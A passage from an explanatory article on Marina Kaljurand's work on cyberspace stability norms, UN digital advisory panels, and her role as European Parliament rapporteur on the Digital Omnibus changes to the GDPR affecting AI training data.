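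The commission's members were former officials, engineers, academics and people from industry, and did not represent governments. Kaljurand's co-chairs were Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India. The commission compared about 150 draft norms from other organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Global commission on stability of the cyberspace, towards a cyber stability framework*, and wrote eight of its own. These eight were addressed to companies and other private actors as well as states.

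The best-known norm from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, published in November 2017, concerns the "public core" of the internet. Under it, nobody should intentionally and substantially damage the core's general availability or integrity, or knowingly allow others to do so. *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018) lists four parts of the core.

| Part of the public core | What it includes |
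|---|---|
| Routing and forwarding | The exchange points and main routers that carry data between networks |
| Names and numbers | The domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones, and the bodies that allocate those numbers |
| Cryptographic security | The keys and certificates that show a website or user is genuine |
| Physical transmission | Land and undersea cables, landing stations and data centres |

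The commission had asked experts to score types of infrastructure from zero to ten for how much they deserved protection. Every type scored above six, so the survey supported a broad definition but gave little guidance on what to exclude. The norm's wording limits its scope more than the survey did. Tapping a cable to spy on one target would not normally damage the general availability of the internet, and the definition excludes cables that serve only one company's customers.

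The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace had in mind incidents like the 2011 break-in at the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar, in which the intruder issued false certificates that could make an impostor's website look genuine. In its *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021), the commission said that investigators had linked most such incidents to states or their affiliates and had found only one that was probably the work of criminals.

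Kaljurand did not invent the norm herself. The commission acknowledges earlier work, including a 2015 book by the Dutch scholar Dennis Broeders, and there is no public evidence that she drafted the text. In May 2018 the commission added a norm against attacks on the technical infrastructure of elections. *Developments and Challenges in Cybersecurity from the Nation-State Perspective* (Kaljurand, 2018), the slides from her keynote that December, lists the other six, including norms against tampering with products, hijacking people's devices for use in attacks, and offensive operations by private actors.

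According to her biography from the commission, Kaljurand was elected to the Riigikogu in March 2019 and then announced at a meeting in Kobe that she was stepping down as chair. Chertoff and Reddy continued as co-chairs, and she stayed on as a commissioner. The final report, *Advancing Cyberstability*, came out that November.

Governments quickly adopted parts of the work of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a French-led declaration of November 2018, referred to five of the commission's eight norms, according to ICANN's *Meeting with Global Commission on Stability of Cyberspace* (2019). The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 tasked the EU's cybersecurity agency with helping governments develop policies to protect the public core of the internet. This made the concept part of binding law, but the act does not prohibit states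 from attacking the core. Two UN reports in 2021 called on states to avoid harming the general availability or integrity of the internet.

Russia also adopted the term "public core", arguing in a 2021 paper for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that states must guarantee the core's stability. The commission objected that it had written the rule to restrain governments, but Russia was using it to support more government control of an internet that private and technical bodies largely run.

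### The case against voluntary norms

A voluntary norm is unlikely to stop a government that attacks in secret and denies it. Russia's expert joined the UN expert group's consensus on the norm protecting critical infrastructure. In December 2015, five months after the UN published the group's report, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out. ECFR's *The UN GGE is dead* argues that rules must be binding and violations punished, and that the UN process achieved neither.

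Kaljurand told PRISM that states should know that retaliation would follow if they violated norms, and that no single method of deterrence was enough. She gave the example of Estonia, which after 2007 put people it had identified as attackers on the entry blacklist for Europe's Schengen area. But a ban only works against people a government can identify, and it does little to the state behind them.

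She recommended that the EU help build up the defences of governments that say they cannot control what happens on their networks. This is a good answer when a government does lack the capacity, but it does not deal with governments that are lying.

In another chapter of *International Cyber Norms*, Toni Erskine and Madeline Carr offer a partial defence, arguing that a state that hides its part in an attack may be tacitly admitting that the attack was wrong. But they also argue that a proposed rule becomes a norm only when states have accepted it and act on it, and by that test much of what the UN group and the GCSC wrote was still an aspiration.

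EuRepoC's *International Cybersecurity Orchestral Manoeuvres in the Dark* (2023) makes a different criticism, that putting voluntary commitments ahead of international law weakens respect for the law. The UN group's treatment of due diligence supports this, because the group only recommended what a court had enforced as a duty in 1949. Kaljurand acknowledged that the duty's legal status online was unconfirmed, but saw discussing norms as a way towards agreement on the law.

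Kaljurand told EU Cyber Direct that some big countries can apply "only the norms that suit them", and noted that the United States, Russia and China had not joined the Paris Call. The United States joined later, in 2021. In her view, Estonia does not have that freedom and needs agreed rules to survive. The norms at least let a small country accuse an attacker of breaking a standard that the attacker's government has endorsed, but there is little evidence that they have prevented attacks.

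### Two UN advisory bodies

Kaljurand also sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in 2018–2019. The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, co-chaired the panel. Its June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, recommended that AI systems be able to explain their decisions, that humans remain accountable for how these systems are used, and that nobody delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. There is no public record of what Kaljurand contributed to these joint recommendations.

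In 2020 she joined the UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, according to the European Leadership Network. The board advises the Secretary-General on arms control and oversees the UN's disarmament research institute, which had been a consultant to both of her expert groups.

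## In the European Parliament since 2019

Kaljurand joined the Social Democrats (SDE) in June 2018. In 2016 she had been the public's first choice for president but had no party's support in the electoral college. Voters elect members of the European Parliament directly, so her popularity mattered much more in a European election.

Kaljurand won a seat in the Riigikogu in March 2019 and held it for about three months. SDE took just under 10 per cent of the vote in that election and 23 per cent in the European election on 26 May, when Kaljurand received more than 65,000 of its roughly 77,000 votes. Estonia allocates its seats according to each party's total, so her votes also helped elect SDE's second member, the former foreign minister Sven Mikser. The party kept both seats in June 2024. Kaljurand received over 45,000 of its roughly 71,000 votes, about 20,000 fewer than in 2019 but still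 almost two-thirds of the party's total.

In her first term, she was a full member of LIBE, the committee that deals with data protection, policing and migration. She also chaired the Parliament's delegation for relations with the South Caucasus, which covered Armenia and Azerbaijan during and after their 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Delegations talk to foreign parliaments and have no part in making EU law.

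The Parliament's civil liberties committee (LIBE) elected Kaljurand first vice-chair on 23 July 2024, by 49 votes to 25 for Marieke Ehlers of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). According to her Parliament profile, her other full membership is in the delegation to Euronest, an assembly of MEPs and parliamentarians from the EU's eastern neighbours. In early 2026 she spoke in the plenary debate on four years of war in Ukraine and asked the Commission about Nicaragua's visa requirement for some EU citizens.

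### Artificial intelligence

On 20 January 2021 the Parliament adopted a resolution on military and civilian uses of AI by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. The majority wanted an EU strategy to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that a human must make any decision to kill. The UN panel that included Kaljurand had made similar recommendations in 2019. Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, drafted the resolution, and neither its text nor the vote totals show Kaljurand's own view. The resolution was not binding, and the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

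LIBE and the internal market committee (IMCO) jointly led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, with Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei as rapporteurs. When the Commission proposed to amend the act in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the two committees chose Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, as rapporteurs, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) gave their seat in LIBE's negotiations on that bill to Kristian Vigenin of Bulgaria. The committees approved the deal with the governments on 2 June 2026 by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) reported. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

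Kaljurand did not lead on either bill. She influences AI through data law, because developers train models on text and images that contain a lot of personal information.

### The other omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend seven EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and repeal four others. Much of it is technical. For example, companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and would do so through a single EU entry point. The changes that matter for AI are those to the GDPR.

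LIBE and the industry committee (ITRE) are jointly responsible for the bill. Kaljurand became LIBE's rapporteur in January 2026. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists the members who follow the bill for the other groups, including Oliver Schenk for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and Irena Joveva for the liberal Renew Europe.

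ITRE's choice, which emerged on 11 February, was more controversial. The committee had picked Aura Salla, a Finnish EPP member who had run Meta's EU affairs office. Two weeks later, Transparency International EU and other organisations asked the committee to reverse the decision in a letter, *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Salla stayed, and she and Kaljurand have had to write a single text.

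### Three changes to the GDPR

The GDPR applies only to "personal data", which means information about an identifiable person. Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its patient records with codes, keeps the list that links codes to names, and sends the coded records to an AI company. Lawyers call this pseudonymisation. The records remain personal data for the hospital because it can still identify every patient. The company can identify a patient only if it gets hold of the list or recognises someone from a rare disease and a postcode.

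Under the Commission's proposal, the records would not be personal data for a company that lacked the means to identify the patients, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains. The GDPR would then not cover the company's use of the records, so the patients could not use it to demand that the company show them their data or erase it. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when coded data stops being personal.

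This partly matches a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who receives it. But the Commission added that data would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify the people in it. The court had taken a stricter view in a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, holding that they could be personal data for a carmaker too if it supplied them to businesses able to link them to owners.

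The new definition drew opposition in February 2026 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national data protection authorities act together, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. In the press release on their joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that the definition was out of line with the case law and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". They also wanted to delete the Commission's new power. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) disagreed, arguing that the authorities read "personal data" almost without limit and that somebody else should therefore interpret it. There is a case for a second opinion, but the Commission is an odd choice to give it, since it is also trying to make European companies more competitive.

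The second change concerns the legal ground for using personal data. Consent is one ground, but AI developers cannot ask everyone who has ever posted on a public website, so they rely on "legitimate interest". A company using this ground must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Those people can object to the use of their data.

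The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, under which companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, limit the data they collect, tell people more about its use, and respect any objection without asking for reasons. In its guide *The Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Loyens & Loeff welcomes this as a clearer legal basis for training, testing and validation.

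The article would change less than it seems to, because the EDPB already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify AI training if a company passes the usual test. The dispute is about how strictly regulators would apply the test afterwards. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) fears that regulators would read the article as a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is legal. The worry is reasonable because a regulator would find it harder to rule against a purpose that the law names. The right to object is also weaker than it sounds, because people rarely know that a developer has collected their data, and removing it from a trained model is difficult.

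The third change covers sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits its use unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. A developer that copies millions of web pages will inevitably pick up some posts in which people describe their depression or their faith. Under the current rules, those posts can put the legality of the whole training set in doubt.

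The Commission responded by proposing a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for developing and operating AI. A developer would have to try to keep sensitive data out and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could lawfully leave the data in the model indefinitely but would have to prevent the model from revealing it.

### "Technological neutrality"

Kaljurand criticised the special treatment of AI at LIBE's first hearing on the two omnibus bills, on 26 January 2026. Ermert reports in *Digital "Omnibus"*, an article for the German technology site heise, that she asked whether processing personal data was automatically safer in AI models than in other applications. If AI needed fewer safeguards than other processing, she said, then "technological neutrality, of (the) GDPR will no longer exist". Andrews, in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus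 skepticism*, understood her to mean the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, while Ermert describes a broader privilege for AI companies. Her objection applies to both the bias clause, which was in the AI bill, and the broader exception, which is in Kaljurand's own bill.

Ana Gallego Torres, the Commission's director-general for justice, replied that the change only allowed for the possibility that personal information would end up in AI training. Developers would still have to meet the requirements for legitimate interest, and developing AI would not count as a legitimate interest in itself.

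A company that wants to use sensitive data needs both a legal ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Gallego Torres answered that the first requirement would stay, but Kaljurand's objection was that the Commission would relax the second for AI alone.

Kaljurand was right that the new exception treats AI differently from other technologies. If some health details ended up in a data set by accident, a company training an AI model on it could use the exception, but a company analysing the same data with ordinary statistics could not. EDRi makes the same criticism of Article 88c. Still, a law can have good reasons for such a difference. The Commission's best argument is that nobody can filter a web-sized training set perfectly, so a strict ban would either stop such training in Europe or go unenforced. Kaljurand's question about safety is the right test of that argument, and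 the answer does not favour the Commission, because language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them to strangers. The duty to block such outputs is meant to deal with this, but it depends on safeguards that users have often bypassed.

She had made a similar argument at the UN, where she wanted states to apply existing law to computer networks before anyone wrote special rules for them.

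### The draft report and the governments' position

The LIBE draft, Kaljurand's side of the work, circulated first, in June 2026. It would have strengthened privacy protections and rolled back some of the relief the Commission had offered companies, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. The joint report with Salla followed on 25 June and largely kept LIBE's safeguards on people's rights over their data and on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). It also added rules on data intermediaries (businesses that help others share data), more oversight under the Data Act and some cybersecurity measures. Kaljurand seems to have given up little on privacy to get a joint text, though a draft report is only the opening position in the Parliament's own negotiations.

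On 1 July she said that the reform should leave the definition of personal data alone. She also criticised the governments for failing to agree among themselves and warned that more delay could weaken the legislation (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The rapporteurs presented their report in committee on 13 July, and Tar expected talks on amendments after the summer (2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*).

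The governments settled their position in the Council on 21 October. The table compares it with the present law and the Commission's proposal.

| Issue | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Coded data may or may not be personal for a recipient, depending on the case | Coded data is not personal for a company that cannot identify anyone | No change to the definition, but new rules on pseudonymisation |
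| Legitimate interest for AI training | Possible if the company passes the usual test | Possible under a new article on AI | Possible under the existing Article 6, with clarifications and a right to object |
| Sensitive data in AI | Prohibited unless an existing exception applies | New exception for AI | New exception for AI, with added safeguards |

The Council had come to share Kaljurand's view of the definition independently of her July statement. Member states had opposed the change since February, partly under the influence of the data protection authorities, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. By April a majority of delegations wanted to delete the change, according to a note from the Council of the EU. Her statement mattered more as a sign that the Parliament's negotiator would not try to restore it.

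The new rules on pseudonymisation could still reopen the question. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article for the German site netzpolitik.org, Rudl argues that the Council only appears to have left the definition alone, and that it wrote these rules to make AI training easier. The EDPB would give technical and legal guidance on the rules, which should limit the risk because the EDPB opposed the new definition.

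The Council and Kaljurand disagree more on sensitive data. The Council kept the exception for AI that she had objected to in January. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), it added safeguards to the exception and extended the same treatment to biometric verification, such as unlocking a device with a face. The added safeguards partly answer her complaint that AI would need fewer of them, but the law would still not be neutral because the exception would apply to AI and not to other software.

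Estonia voted against the Council's position, along with Germany and Austria. Rudl reports that Germany had wanted the effects assessed beforehand but gives no reason for Estonia's vote, so it is unclear whether the Estonian government shared Kaljurand's objections.

### Where the bill stands

At the beginning of December 2026 the Digital Omnibus was still in the Parliament's committees. IMCO, which gives an opinion on the bill, had scheduled its vote for 10 November, according to MediaLaws' tracker. Rudl expected the Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, which it must do before it can start negotiating with the Council and the Commission. The governments, which Kaljurand had criticised in July for being slow, had been waiting for the Parliament since October.

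Her difficulty is finding a majority. Members tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, and the Austrian campaign group noyb graded them by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy. In noyb's *Ranking* (2026), only S&D, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores, and the EPP, Salla's group, did worst. noyb campaigns against the omnibus, so its grades measure agreement with its own views, but they give a fair idea of where the groups stand. The three groups with positive scores hold about a third of the seats and would fall short of a majority even with all of Renew, so Kaljurand needs votes from the EPP. The EPP could instead pass a text with the groups to its right.

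The Commission has not conceded that its proposal would weaken privacy. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, told a conference of privacy professionals in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).
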